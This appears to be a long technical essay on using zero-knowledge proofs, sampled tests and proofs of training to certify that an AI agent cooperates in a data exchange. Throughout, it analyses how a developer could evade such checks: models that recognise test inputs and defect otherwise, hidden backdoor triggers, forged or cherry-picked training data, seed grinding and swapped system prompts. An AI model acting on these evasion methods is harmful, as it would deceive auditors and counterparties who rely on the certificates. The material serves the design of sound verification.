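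A model that defects on 1% of messages has about 1 chance in 12 trillion of passing the test. But the test can also reject good models. One that defects on 0.01% of messages, a tenth of the rate the condition allows, would still fail about 26% of the time. Tighter bounds require many more proofs. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million, or nearly six years at a minute each.

B might also keep submitting models until one passes. A model with a violation rate of 0.1% would pass after about 20 attempts on average. The companies can limit the number of attempts or demand a larger sample. With 9,000 messages, the same model would pass about once in 8,000 attempts.

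A violation rate of 0.1% in the data exchange causes A only a small average loss if every exchange is worth the same. When A's agent always cooperates, B gains 2 points and A loses 3 from each defection, so A loses an average of 0.003 points per exchange. But A could lose far more if B's model defects only when the data are exceptionally valuable.

### Why the test must come after the commitment

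The calculation assumes that the referee chooses the messages independently of the model. If B sees them first, it can build a model that passes the test and misbehaves on all other messages.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an insurance company that wants to reject claims but has to pass an accuracy test. The company takes the auditor's test cases with their correct answers, makes slightly altered copies of each case, labels the copies "reject", and trains a decision tree on both. The tree gets every test case right and rejects nearly all other claims. In experiments on standard datasets, models built in a similar way could score over 99% on the test data and under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution.

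Every proof in this attack is valid. The company could even prove that it had followed the normal training procedure, because only the training data is deceptive. The attack worked even when the company knew only part of the test, and adding more copies of the test cases let the forged data pass a common statistical check for unusual data. Most of the experiments used decision trees, though preliminary results suggest that the attack also works on neural networks. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable, often because their designers allowed public test data or didn't specify when the provider would see the test.

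The remedy is for B to commit to its weights before the referee draws the test, and to make its proofs only afterwards. Luck and colleagues prove that this order gives a guarantee about the whole distribution, in a version that tolerates some errors. To check for an error rate of t, the auditor accepts any model whose observed rate is at most t + δ, and concludes that the true rate is at most t + 2δ. The chance of accepting a model wrongly or rejecting a good one is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), which is about 0.07% with 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.02. Halving δ at the same confidence requires 40,000 inputs. The formula suits ordinary accuracy tests better than tests for rare violations, since bounding the error rate at 0.1%, also at that confidence, would take 16 million inputs.

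Neither company should control which test messages are drawn. A could choose unrepresentative messages, or ones designed to extract information about B's model. B could cheat even if the test came from a hash of its own commitment, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform. A commitment includes a secret random number, so B could keep changing that number until the hash produced an easy test. If each try had a 5% chance of producing one, this would take about 20 tries on average. A safer method is for the referee to publish a random seed after B commits, and for an agreed program to turn the seed into messages. The messages can be used only once, because B can train its next model on them.

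### When real inputs differ from the test

The 0.1% bound applies only to the distribution the referee sampled. If the test consists of short, polite offers and A's agent sends long arguments or deliberate tricks, the true violation rate could be anything. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to fairness certificates that rest on a fixed dataset.

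The bound also fails if B's model can recognise test messages. Suppose every test message mentions an invented company, while real messages mention A. The model could cooperate when the invented name appeared and defect otherwise. B would then have 3,000 valid proofs for a model that would defect against A with the same weights. The test messages therefore have to be indistinguishable from real ones, including in details such as names, dates and the size of the deal.

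Even test messages that perfectly imitated real ones would miss a trigger that hardly ever occurs by chance, such as a 20-character password. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient testing will find.

One response is to audit real inputs instead of test inputs. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, describes such an audit for group fairness. A typical requirement is demographic parity, where a bank approves nearly the same share of applicants from each group. The bank commits to its model and answers applicants as usual. Each applicant sends the auditor a hash of the query and the answer. Later, the bank proves in zero knowledge that its recorded decisions meet the requirement. For a random sample of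 these decisions, it also proves that the records match the applicants' hashes and that the committed model produced the answers.

To change the measured gap between two groups by ε, the bank must falsify at least a share ε/2 of one group's records. If the auditor samples ν records from each group, the chance that the bank escapes is at most

(1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 3,800 records checked from each group, a bank that misstates the gap by one percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of going undetected. If it misstates the gap by a quarter of a percentage point, the chance rises to 0.9%. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of applicants, so 7,600 checks are enough for a million decisions.

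The bank doesn't know in advance which decisions the auditor will check, so behaving well only during a test doesn't help it. But the method assumes that the bank can't invent applicants or collude with real ones. For the data exchange, the main problem is that B already has its 5 points by the time an audit catches B, so the method would help only if A could punish B later, for instance by keeping a deposit.

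### Certificates that cover every input in a set

A universal property allows no exceptions, even rare ones. The best-studied example is local robustness, which means that a model gives the same answer to an input x₀ and to every input within a distance ε of it. Numerical inputs have infinitely many such neighbours, but a finite argument can cover them all. The prover finds this argument privately and then proves in zero knowledge that it is correct, much as B supplied the result of a division as "advice" in an inference proof.

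*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses this idea to certify individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same decision. For example, a loan applicant receives a decision and a radius ε. The decision would be the same for anyone whose other details were within ε of the applicant's, whatever their gender. FairProof finds ε by solving a robustness problem for each possible value of the sensitive feature and taking the smallest resulting radius.

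The method relies on the structure of ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron either passes on its input or outputs 0. This divides the space of possible applicants into regions, and within each region the network reduces to a linear formula. FairProof starts in the applicant's region and repeatedly crosses the nearest unexplored boundary until it reaches one where the decision changes. It measures the distance to the infinite plane that contains a boundary, which is easier to prove than the distance to the boundary itself. The reported radius may therefore be too small but is never too large. The bank then proves that every region belongs to its committed network, that the distances are correct and that it crossed the boundaries in the right order.

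The largest network that Yadav and colleagues tested had two hidden layers, with 8 and 2 neurons. On a set of German credit applications, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and occupied 43.5 kB. Every applicant needs a new proof, and each proof reveals how many walls between regions the search crossed. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method is impractical for large networks.

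OATH, which postpones its proofs until the audit, is much faster for the applicant. Franzese and colleagues report that someone applying to a 130-parameter network waits 236 seconds with FairProof and 0.23 seconds with OATH. For an image network with 42.5 million parameters, they estimate that auditing a million answers would take about 116 days of computing, while proving every answer would take 17 years.

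But the two systems prove different kinds of fairness. Suppose a lender approves men who earn more than $50,000 and women who earn less. If half the applicants of each gender qualify, the lender satisfies demographic parity, even though changing any applicant's gender would reverse the decision. OATH would certify this lender if the audit checked only demographic parity, but FairProof would expose the problem for each applicant.

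A third approach calculates an upper limit on unfairness directly from the weights. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) do this in *FairZK*, using quantities such as a matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. They proved the limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The proof avoids running the network on large numbers of inputs, but a limit derived from these coarse quantities may be well above the true level of unfairness.

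### Why exact verification is hard

A small example shows why exact methods such as FairProof's scale so badly. Suppose that a message consists of one number x between −1 and 1, and that the model's score for "defect" minus its score for "cooperate" is

d(x) = x/2 − ReLU(x) − 0.2.

The model cooperates whenever d is negative. We can verify that d is always negative by checking two cases. If x is at most 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and d = x/2 − 0.2, which is at most −0.2. If x is at least 0, the ReLU outputs x and d = −x/2 − 0.2, which is also at most −0.2. So the model cooperates on every message.

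One neuron led to two cases, so fifty neurons can lead to 2⁵⁰, more than a quadrillion. Good algorithms skip most of these cases in practice, but deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network produce required outputs, such as ones that violate a property, is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone given such an input can run the network and check it. It is as hard as any other problem in NP because ReLU networks can compute any logical formula. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y" and 1 − x computes "not x", and any formula can be built from these two operations. If x can be anything between 0 and 1, adding the output x − ReLU(2x − 1) and requiring it to be 0 forces x to be exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether some input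 produces the required outputs is then the same as asking whether some combination of true and false satisfies the formula, which is the NP-complete problem of Boolean satisfiability.

A company that knows a violating input can easily prove in zero knowledge that one exists, but there may be no short argument that a model has no violating input, and better cryptography would not supply one.

#### Bound propagation

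Bound propagation avoids the explosion of cases by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x) is never less than 0 or x. If we replace it with 0, d is at most x/2 − 0.2, and if we replace it with x, d is at most −x/2 − 0.2. Both bounds can reach 0.3, so neither rules out a positive d, and the method can't certify the model even though the model always cooperates. If the constant were −0.6 instead of −0.2, neither bound could exceed −0.1 and the method would certify the model. In exact arithmetic, the method never certifies a false claim, but it misses true claims that hold by too small a margin.

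Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove such certificates in zero knowledge with a system called PANDA. PANDA is based on CROWN, a widely used method that works through a network layer by layer, using straight lines to bound the activation functions and find lower and upper limits for every neuron. The prover runs CROWN privately, commits to the lines and limits, and then proves that each line is valid and that the lines combine correctly.

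Checking the lines is harder for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, because a line can lie above the curve at many tested points and still cross it between two of them. Zhong and colleagues show that four points are enough: the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. The gap between line and curve must be smallest at one of these points, so if the line is above the curve at all four, it is above it throughout the interval.

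PANDA took 226 seconds to certify one image for a ReLU network with 2.9 million parameters, and up to 334 seconds for same-sized networks with smooth activations. Verification took 10 to 14 seconds. CROWN alone takes less than half a second, so adding the zero-knowledge proof makes certification several hundred times slower. On FairProof's small network, PANDA took about half as long as FairProof to generate a proof, but FairProof's proofs are smaller and quicker to check.

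These timings come from a version without the masking that hides the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect masking to increase the times by only a small constant factor. The certificates also concern quantised calculations. PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified in the tests, but they have no proof that rounding can never produce a false certificate.

| System | What the proof establishes | Largest network | Proving time |
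|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One applicant's decision doesn't depend on a sensitive feature | 130 parameters | 236 s per applicant |
| PANDA | One input and all its close neighbours get the same answer | 2.9 million parameters | 226–334 s per input |
| FairZK | The model's overall unfairness is below a limit | 47 million parameters | 343 s |
| OATH | Groups get similar approval rates on real queries | 42.5 million parameters (estimate) | 9.7 s per query on average |

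Certificates of this kind are much harder to produce when A's agent writes free text than when it fills in a form. If the form allows a price between $10 and $20 and a quantity between 1 and 100, B could try to certify that its model cooperates for all permitted values. In free text, one added "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a small neighbourhood around one message covers very little of what A's agent might write. A neighbourhood large enough to contain every possible message would probably make the bounds too loose to be useful.

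### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved results about a model's performance over its entire input space. They used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's weights carry out its task, to find shortcuts in the proofs.

The experiment used 151 small single-layer transformers, each trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs were few enough to check every one and compare the result with those of shorter proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

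| Type of proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | at least 99.92% |
| Use the model's overall structure | 2²⁵ | at least 95.31% |
| Also use a detailed explanation of its weights | 2²¹ | at least 70.2% |

The models give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. For the second type of proof, Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The proof then only needs to check the simple inputs. The third type replaces parts of the model with approximations. For instance, one pattern in the table of attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a proof can use that pattern alone and assume the worst case for everything else.

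The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and loses less than 5 percentage points of proven accuracy. The next cuts it by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that the approximation described more faithfully. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of how a model works.

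The main obstacle is how errors accumulate. Each approximation introduces a small error, and in the real model these errors mostly don't reinforce one another. But unless researchers can explain why, the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. In one case, involving a model with a single layer, the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. Large language models have dozens of layers.

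Gross and colleagues didn't use zero-knowledge proofs, but their method would work well with them. Each of their proofs combines an argument that holds for any weights with a calculation on one model's weights. B could publish the argument and prove only the calculation in zero knowledge, though its choice of argument might reveal something about how its model works. A zero-knowledge proof multiplies the computation needed for every operation, so the difference between a calculation of 2²⁵ operations and one of 2⁴⁷ matters a great deal.

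Even so, a guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong. Testing a random sample of 3,000 inputs would usually show, with 95% confidence, that these models are more than 99% accurate. The compact proof's lower figure is certain, but neither method would assure A that B hadn't hidden a trigger among the remaining inputs.

### Defining the property first

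Some of these limits may ease, since faster provers would make larger samples practical and better verification methods would tighten the bounds. The two companies would still have to specify what to prove, because every method described here needs a formula or a program that determines whether a model has the property. Gross and colleagues say their approach can cover any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification", but nobody has one for "honest" or "cooperative" in the everyday sense.

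Fairness, for example, is hard to define formally, even though researchers have worked on it since 2011. OATH supports four definitions of group fairness, while FairProof uses one of individual fairness. A lender with opposite rules for men and women can meet one definition while violating another. A lender that rejects everybody satisfies both demographic parity and individual fairness, but a valid proof of this would not help its applicants.

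Honesty is even harder to prove. The companies could define an honest model as one that answers a set of factual questions correctly, but this would test knowledge rather than honesty. It would fail a model that makes innocent mistakes and pass one that lies only about other subjects. They could instead require the model's statements to match what it internally represents as true. B would then need an exact rule for reading those representations from the weights, and there is no agreed rule to use in a proof.

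In the data exchange, "cooperate" means sending good data. The companies might define good data as a file with 10,000 rows, no missing entries and every value within a plausible range, but B could satisfy this definition with invented numbers. Or they might use a second model as a judge and count any file that it scores above 90 as good. This makes the statement precise, and B could prove that both models ran correctly. But the property is then "scores above 90 with this judge", which gives B a reason to train its model to exploit the judge's mistakes. South and colleagues likewise accept that proven test scores are only as useful as the evaluation behind them.

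The one-bit condition avoids this difficulty because the companies can list every input and every acceptable answer. A fixed form with a few numbers may nearly avoid it. For anything broader, B can prove only a substitute for the property A wants, and A has to judge how easily a model could satisfy the substitute and still send junk.

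## Proving how a model was trained

The two companies may agree on how to produce a cooperative model even though they have no formula for "cooperative". They could choose a public base model and specify how to train it on examples of agents that cooperate after a 1 and defect after a 0. The condition would reward any agent whose weights came from this procedure. B would then need a proof of training, which shows that committed weights resulted from running a stated procedure on committed data. B would have to keep its examples secret, because anyone who had the base model, the examples and the random choices could repeat the training and obtain B's weights.

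### From one update to a whole training run

Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly measures a model's error on a small batch of examples and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts wx from an input x. If w is 3, x is 2 and the correct answer is 10, the model predicts 6 and its squared error is 16. The gradient, which is the rate at which the squared error changes with w, is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 3 − 0.01 × (−16) = 3.16, and the squared error falls to about 13.5.

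B can prove this update by committing to the old weight, the example and the new weight, and then proving that they fit the formula. A whole run takes four steps:

1. B commits to its training examples and to the starting weights.
2. The companies fix the learning rate and the batch size, and a public source of randomness determines the order of the examples.
3. For each update, B proves that it calculated the error, the gradient and the new weights correctly.
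4. B combines these proofs and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

The proof must also restrict the starting weights. Otherwise B could start from a model already trained to defect, make one tiny update on a cooperative example, and give a valid proof of that update. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) requires training to start from random weights or a public model. It also requires the order of the examples to come from public randomness, so that the trainer can't influence the result by choosing the order.

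Proving an update uses the same tools as proving an inference, because calculating gradients is also mostly matrix multiplication. But training needs more precise arithmetic. If B stores weights in hundredths, an update of 0.003 rounds to 0 and the weight doesn't change. For the image network MobileNet v2, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues took 47.5 seconds to prove an update on one image when they stored numbers in units of 1/4,096, and 328 seconds when the units were eight times finer.

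If B handed over a separate proof for every update, A would have to check thousands of them. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with Kaizen, a system that uses recursive proofs. After the second update, B proves both that the update was correct and that it holds a valid proof for the first. The third proof covers the third update and the validity of the second proof, and so on. A checks only the latest proof, which covers the entire run. B doesn't have to fix the number of updates in advance, so it can resume training later and extend the chain.

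### What training proofs cost

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. Each update took 22 minutes to prove. Regardless of the number of updates, the final proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to verify. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead reports that Kaizen took about 18 minutes per update, including commitments, and produced a 1.63 MB proof.

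At 22 minutes per update, proving 1,000 updates takes about 15 days. One pass through 50,000 images takes 3,125 updates, which would take 48 days to prove, and 100 passes would take 13 years.

Other systems are faster, though they prove different things. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combines proofs from different layers and updates without having to follow the order of training. It needs less than a second per update on a graphics processor for a network with 10 million parameters. However, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that neither zkDL nor Kaizen handles softmax, which classifiers normally use in training.

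*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model was trained with a method that protects privacy. For ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million parameters, proving training on 20 batches of 32 images took 86 minutes on one processor core, or about 8 seconds per image. Kaizen took 82 seconds per image, but on a different network and computer.

For language models, researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. A popular method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, the correction can be the product of two thin matrices totaling 65,536 numbers, instead of 16.8 million. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves a LoRA update on a single text in 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. Commitments take another 156 to 554 seconds, and B would have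 to repeat at least some of that work for each update because the intermediate values change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also combines the proofs of separate updates into one. Xia and colleagues report that it takes 17 to 31 seconds per update on two to four graphics processors, but the model's size is not stated.

The table multiplies these times by 1,000 updates. For *VeriLoRA*, it leaves out the commitments.

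| System | Model | Data per update | Proving time per update | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 16 images | 22 minutes | 15 days |
| ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | 1 image | 328 s | 3.8 days |
| VeriDP | ResNet-18, 11.2 million | 32 images | 258 s | 3.0 days |
| *VeriLoRA* | Language models, 3–13 billion | 1 text | 122–249 s | 1.4–2.9 days |
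| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, size unstated | up to 2,048 tokens | 17–31 s | 5–9 hours |

In practice, fine-tuning often uses many texts per update. At 249 seconds per text, a run of 10,000 updates with 32 texts each would take about two and a half years to prove on one graphics processor. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA update takes roughly 1,000 times as long as performing it. If the same ratio held for training from scratch, a run that cost $1 million would cost about $1 billion to prove.

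For now, B can realistically prove only a short final stage of training, and the proof doesn't cover anything the base model learned earlier. If the base model is public, A can at least test it. If B built it in secret, A learns only that B fine-tuned some unknown model in the agreed way.

### Asking questions about hidden data

A proof of training ties the final weights to a particular dataset, so an auditor can ask questions about that dataset. In ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit et al.), the trainer first proves that its committed weights came from its committed data. An auditor can then propose any function of the data and weights, and the trainer publishes the result with a proof that it was calculated correctly. For example, A could ask how many of B's training examples show an agent defecting after a 1.

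Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits on small models:

- **Censorship.** A user suspects that a recommender system is hiding an item. The company proves how the item ranks against a random sample of others. Estimating its rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while an estimate to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59.
- **Copyright.** The company proves that no training image closely resembles a protected work, according to an agreed measure of similarity. This cost $108 for 1,020 pictures of flowers.
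- **Changed inputs or settings.** The company trains a recommender twice, with one difference, and proves how the recommendations change. This cost $8,456, mostly because it requires two proofs of training.

Proving the training itself cost as little as $282 for an image classifier whose accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal training.

These audits cover only the data the company committed to. If the company starts from a public model, a copyright audit of its own 1,020 images doesn't show whether the public model's developers used the protected work. B should also refuse any function F whose value would reveal its examples.

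### Privacy follows from the procedure

Differential privacy is a case where proving the training procedure is enough. A training procedure T is differentially private if changing one person's record has little effect on the probability of any outcome. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

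Trainers usually achieve this by clipping the gradient from each example to a maximum length C, then adding random noise in proportion to C to each update. If C is 5, a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, is clipped to (3, 4). Clipping limits how far any one record can move the weights, and the noise hides movements of that size. Mathematicians have proved how the privacy loss accumulates over updates, so the privacy settings determine ε and δ whatever the data or network. In tests by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, three networks with 100,000 to 11 million parameters had the same privacy settings, so they all had an ε of 2.92 after 20 batches.

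*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lets a company prove that its whole training run met a stated ε and δ without revealing the data or the model. The researchers note that tests of a finished model can establish only a lower bound on the privacy loss. Such tests may expose a leak, but they can't rule one out. Brave, the browser company where some of the researchers work, adds that firms may break a privacy promise either deliberately or through bugs that are hard to detect.

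The noise has to be truly random, because a trainer who could choose it might cancel its effect. In Confidential-DPproof, an auditor helps generate the randomness and must stay online throughout. Liang and colleagues put its running time at about 100 hours for a simple classifier with 41,000 parameters. VeriDP removes the need for an online auditor by deriving the noise from a secret number that the trainer commits to. But the trainer could try many secret numbers before committing to one, just as B could if a test came from its own commitment, so a public seed would again be safer. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof doesn't certify how the trainer chose settings such as the learning rate.

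Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of the weights. Two companies that promise it could end up with identical weights, one through private training and the other without adding any noise, and only the first would have kept its promise. An auditor checking this promise therefore needs to know how the model was trained. Whether a model cooperates, by contrast, depends on what the finished model does.

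### Cooperative examples don't guarantee a cooperative model

No theorem says that a model trained on cooperative examples will cooperate. A tiny model shows why. Suppose it computes the score

s = w₁b + w₂v

and cooperates if s is positive. Here b is the referee's bit, and v is 1 if the deal is exceptionally valuable and 0 otherwise. The gradient for w₂ always contains the factor v. If every training example is an ordinary deal, that gradient is always 0 and training never changes w₂.

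If w₂ starts at −10 and training brings w₁ to 5, the model's score after a 1 is 5 in an ordinary deal and −5 in a valuable one. The model gives the right answer to every training example but defects in valuable deals, where defection is most profitable. B could produce this model while following the agreed procedure exactly and proving every update.

In this model, A could spot the problem by looking at the public starting weights, but nobody can do this reliably with billions of weights. Large networks also use the same weights in many situations, so training on ordinary deals will usually affect behaviour in valuable ones too. This may well make the model more cooperative, but the companies would have to find out by experiment.

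Such experiments could make a training proof more useful. Suppose A runs the procedure 300 times, with different examples and random choices, and every model passes its tests. A can then be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such runs produce a model that fails. A proof of training would show that B's model came from the same procedure, so A could apply this result to a model it has never seen.

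This reasoning holds only if B's secret examples resemble the ones A used. The companies also have to limit the number of attempts, or B could train hundreds of models and submit the one that defects most often. And like any other test of a finished model, A's tests can miss things such as rare triggers.

Testing B's model directly may be simpler. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT takes this approach and proves nothing about the training procedure. The developer proves how well its committed model predicts texts that an auditor chooses afterwards. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens. They got these times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training took, and a model can pass the test regardless of how it was trained.

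### When the training data are false or selected

A commitment prevents B from changing its examples later, but doesn't prove that they're real. B could invent 10,000 negotiations, commit to them and prove that it trained on every one. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZKAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data, meaning examples designed to cause bad behaviour, like the insurance company's.

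One remedy is for a trusted organisation to approve the records first. It could build a Merkle tree by hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single short value remained. B can then use 16 hashes to prove that a record is among 60,000 approved ones, and can do this inside a zero-knowledge proof to keep the record secret. VeriDP uses Merkle trees to show that every batch comes from the committed dataset. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof fails if the trainer exceeds a quota or uses an example that the agreed data policy forbids.

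Even if every record is approved, B can bias the training by choosing among them. Suppose the organisation approves 10,000 genuine negotiations, and in 500 of them an agent defected after a 1 and profited. B could train on those 500 alone, and each would pass the membership check. The companies can prevent this by requiring B to use every record or a fixed share of each type. But the organisation still has to decide which records are genuine and what a model would learn from them, so A has to trust its judgment as well as the cryptography.

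### Models that a training condition excludes

Suppose B finished training a conditional cooperator a year before the companies published their condition, and B didn't commit to the training data or save the intermediate weights. The model answers every prompt exactly as an approved model would, but B can't prove that it was trained in an approved way, so it counts as a defector and B earns 1 instead of 3. B would have to train again at considerable expense, without improving the model's behaviour.

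Training conditions therefore fail the fairness test, and they would also exclude a developer whose own method produced cooperative models more reliably.

Conditions on the training procedure are still more flexible than identity conditions. One procedure can produce many different sets of weights, and B can extend a recursive proof when it trains its model further. But the procedure has to allow for any changes B makes to the model after training. If B rounds its weights to save memory and the procedure doesn't include rounding, the proof no longer covers the model B wants to use.

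## Making sure the proven model is the one that acts

B can prove that its committed model is cooperative and still send a different model to the exchange. If the model it sends always defects, every proof is still valid and the referee's bit is still a 1, so A's model cooperates and B earns 5.

The exchange can close this gap by rejecting any answer that lacks an inference proof for the actual prompt. B can't produce such a proof for "defect", because the committed model answers "cooperate" after a 1. B could still send nothing, so the exchange should hold A's data until B's proven answer arrives. Then if B never answers, neither company gets useful data, which is no better for B than mutual defection.

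In the one-bit game, B's first proof establishes how its model responds to a 1, so the exchange could act on that answer without B having to run anything. B has to prove each action separately when the prompt contains something nobody knew in advance, such as a message from A's agent.

### What each step has to fix

Suppose A's agent sends a message with its offer. B's agent reads the message, looks up the market price of similar data, checks its notes on earlier deals and answers. If B can secretly change any of these inputs, B may be able to get the answer it wants from a cooperative model and still produce a valid proof.

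| Item | How to fix it | What B could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | B commits to them before the exchange | Run another model |
| System prompt | B commits to it, or the companies agree on the wording | Add an instruction to defect |
| A's message | A signs it, and the proof uses the signed text | Show the model a different message |
| Tools | The companies agree on a list, and suppliers sign their results | Feed the model false prices |
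| Memory | B commits to the notes after each deal and proves that the next deal starts from them | Delete or insert notes |
| Decoding randomness | Both companies contribute to the seed | Try seeds until the model defects |
| Action | The exchange carries out only the action named in the proven output | Ignore the answer and send junk |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which come before all other input to the model. A proof about the weights alone would give A little assurance, because a line such as "defect if the data are worth more than $1 million" can change how a model with the same weights behaves. If B wants to keep its instructions secret, it can commit to them together with the weights and prove that the combination has the property.

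If the model samples its answers, B must not be able to choose the random seed. A model that defects in 1% of samples looks safe, but by trying 300 seeds, B would have a 95% chance of finding one that leads to defection. To prevent this, B can commit to a random number before A sends another, and the sum of the two becomes the seed. B must not get a second seed if it abandons the first.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of record-keeping for AI agents, recommends that the record of a tool call should include the tool, the format of its inputs, the values the agent passed, the result, and the later steps that used the result. An inference proof can cover the agent's request and its response to the result. A signature from the supplier shows where the result came from, though the supplier may still be wrong.

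*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system that links the turns of a long conversation. For each turn, the owner proves that the agent's program correctly combined the user's request, the language model's reply, the tool's output and the previous state. The proofs are recursive, so the owner can't drop, reorder or replace a turn without breaking the chain of proofs.

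However, BAID treats the language model as an outside service. It proves that the reply came over an authenticated connection from a particular server, but not which weights produced it. If B runs the server, B can return any text, so A would need an inference proof as well.

### Fresh challenges and signed actions

B could also reuse an old proof. Suppose A's proof once failed to arrive, so B's model received a 0 and defected. B could save the proof of that answer and present it in a later exchange in which its model received a 1. To prevent this, each exchange issues a new random number, which B includes in the Fiat–Shamir hash so that the proof is valid only for that exchange. The number shouldn't go into the prompt, because the original property proof wouldn't cover the changed input.

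*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* tests this arrangement on a simpler statement. A trading agent proves that a client's order is below a $10 million limit without revealing the amount. The hash covers a fresh random number, the order's reference, the version of the limit and the names of both agents. The server rejected a valid proof when the agent attached it to a different order, and refused orders without a proof. Each proof concerned a single number, so it took only 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1 millisecond to check.

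B should also sign the random number, the proof and the action together. The proof shows that the committed model chose the action, and the signature shows that B authorised it for this exchange. A signature alone would show only that someone with B's key approved the action, whichever model suggested it.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a faster check. Someone runs the declared model again on the recorded input, and the agent proves in zero knowledge that the new output is similar enough to the original. Proving that two texts are similar takes less than a second, while proving a full inference can take minutes. But the proof establishes only that the prover has two similar texts. If B does the second run itself, it can write both texts without using the committed model, so A has to trust whoever repeats the run.

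### What the owner can still do

The exchange can enforce an action only by carrying it out itself. For example, B can deposit a file in advance, and the exchange can release it after checking that it matches a hash in the proven output. If B instead delivers the data later from its own server, one of B's employees can ignore the model's output.

B can also run a second agent. The first cooperates and gives a valid proof for every step, while the second uses A's data to win over A's customers. The proofs show what the committed model did, but they can't show that B did nothing else. BAID registers agents under their owner's verified identity, which would help A hold B responsible for a registered agent, but B has no reason to register an agent it uses to cheat.

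A deposit can deter such cheating if A sometimes detects it. Suppose cheating earns B 5 points instead of 3, and A detects it with probability q. A deposit of D points removes B's expected gain if qD is more than 2, so with q = 0.25 the deposit has to exceed 8 points. Somebody would still have to judge whether B had cheated, and a proof about B's model can't show that.

### Where identity comes back

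These checks reintroduce an exact comparison, because the commitment in the property proof must match the one in the action proof. Otherwise, B could combine a proof about a cooperative model with an answer from another model. The exchange therefore has to track one commitment through the whole transaction.

The payoff is the same for any commitment for which both proofs are valid. Two models with the same behaviour earn the same 3 points even though their commitments differ.

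If B retrains its model, it only needs a new commitment and a new proof, which would take about 42 minutes in total at FlashProve's speeds. It doesn't have to persuade A that the new model is in some sense the same as the old one. The exchange should refuse updates during a transaction, so B must either finish with the old model or start again.

BAID, by contrast, makes a hash of the agent's program part of the agent's identity, so changing the code creates a new identity. This suits its purpose of tracing actions to a particular program and owner. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* includes a similar, optional check on the software that makes the proofs. The check accepts only a registered build, and rebuilding the software can void the registration even if the software behaves the same.

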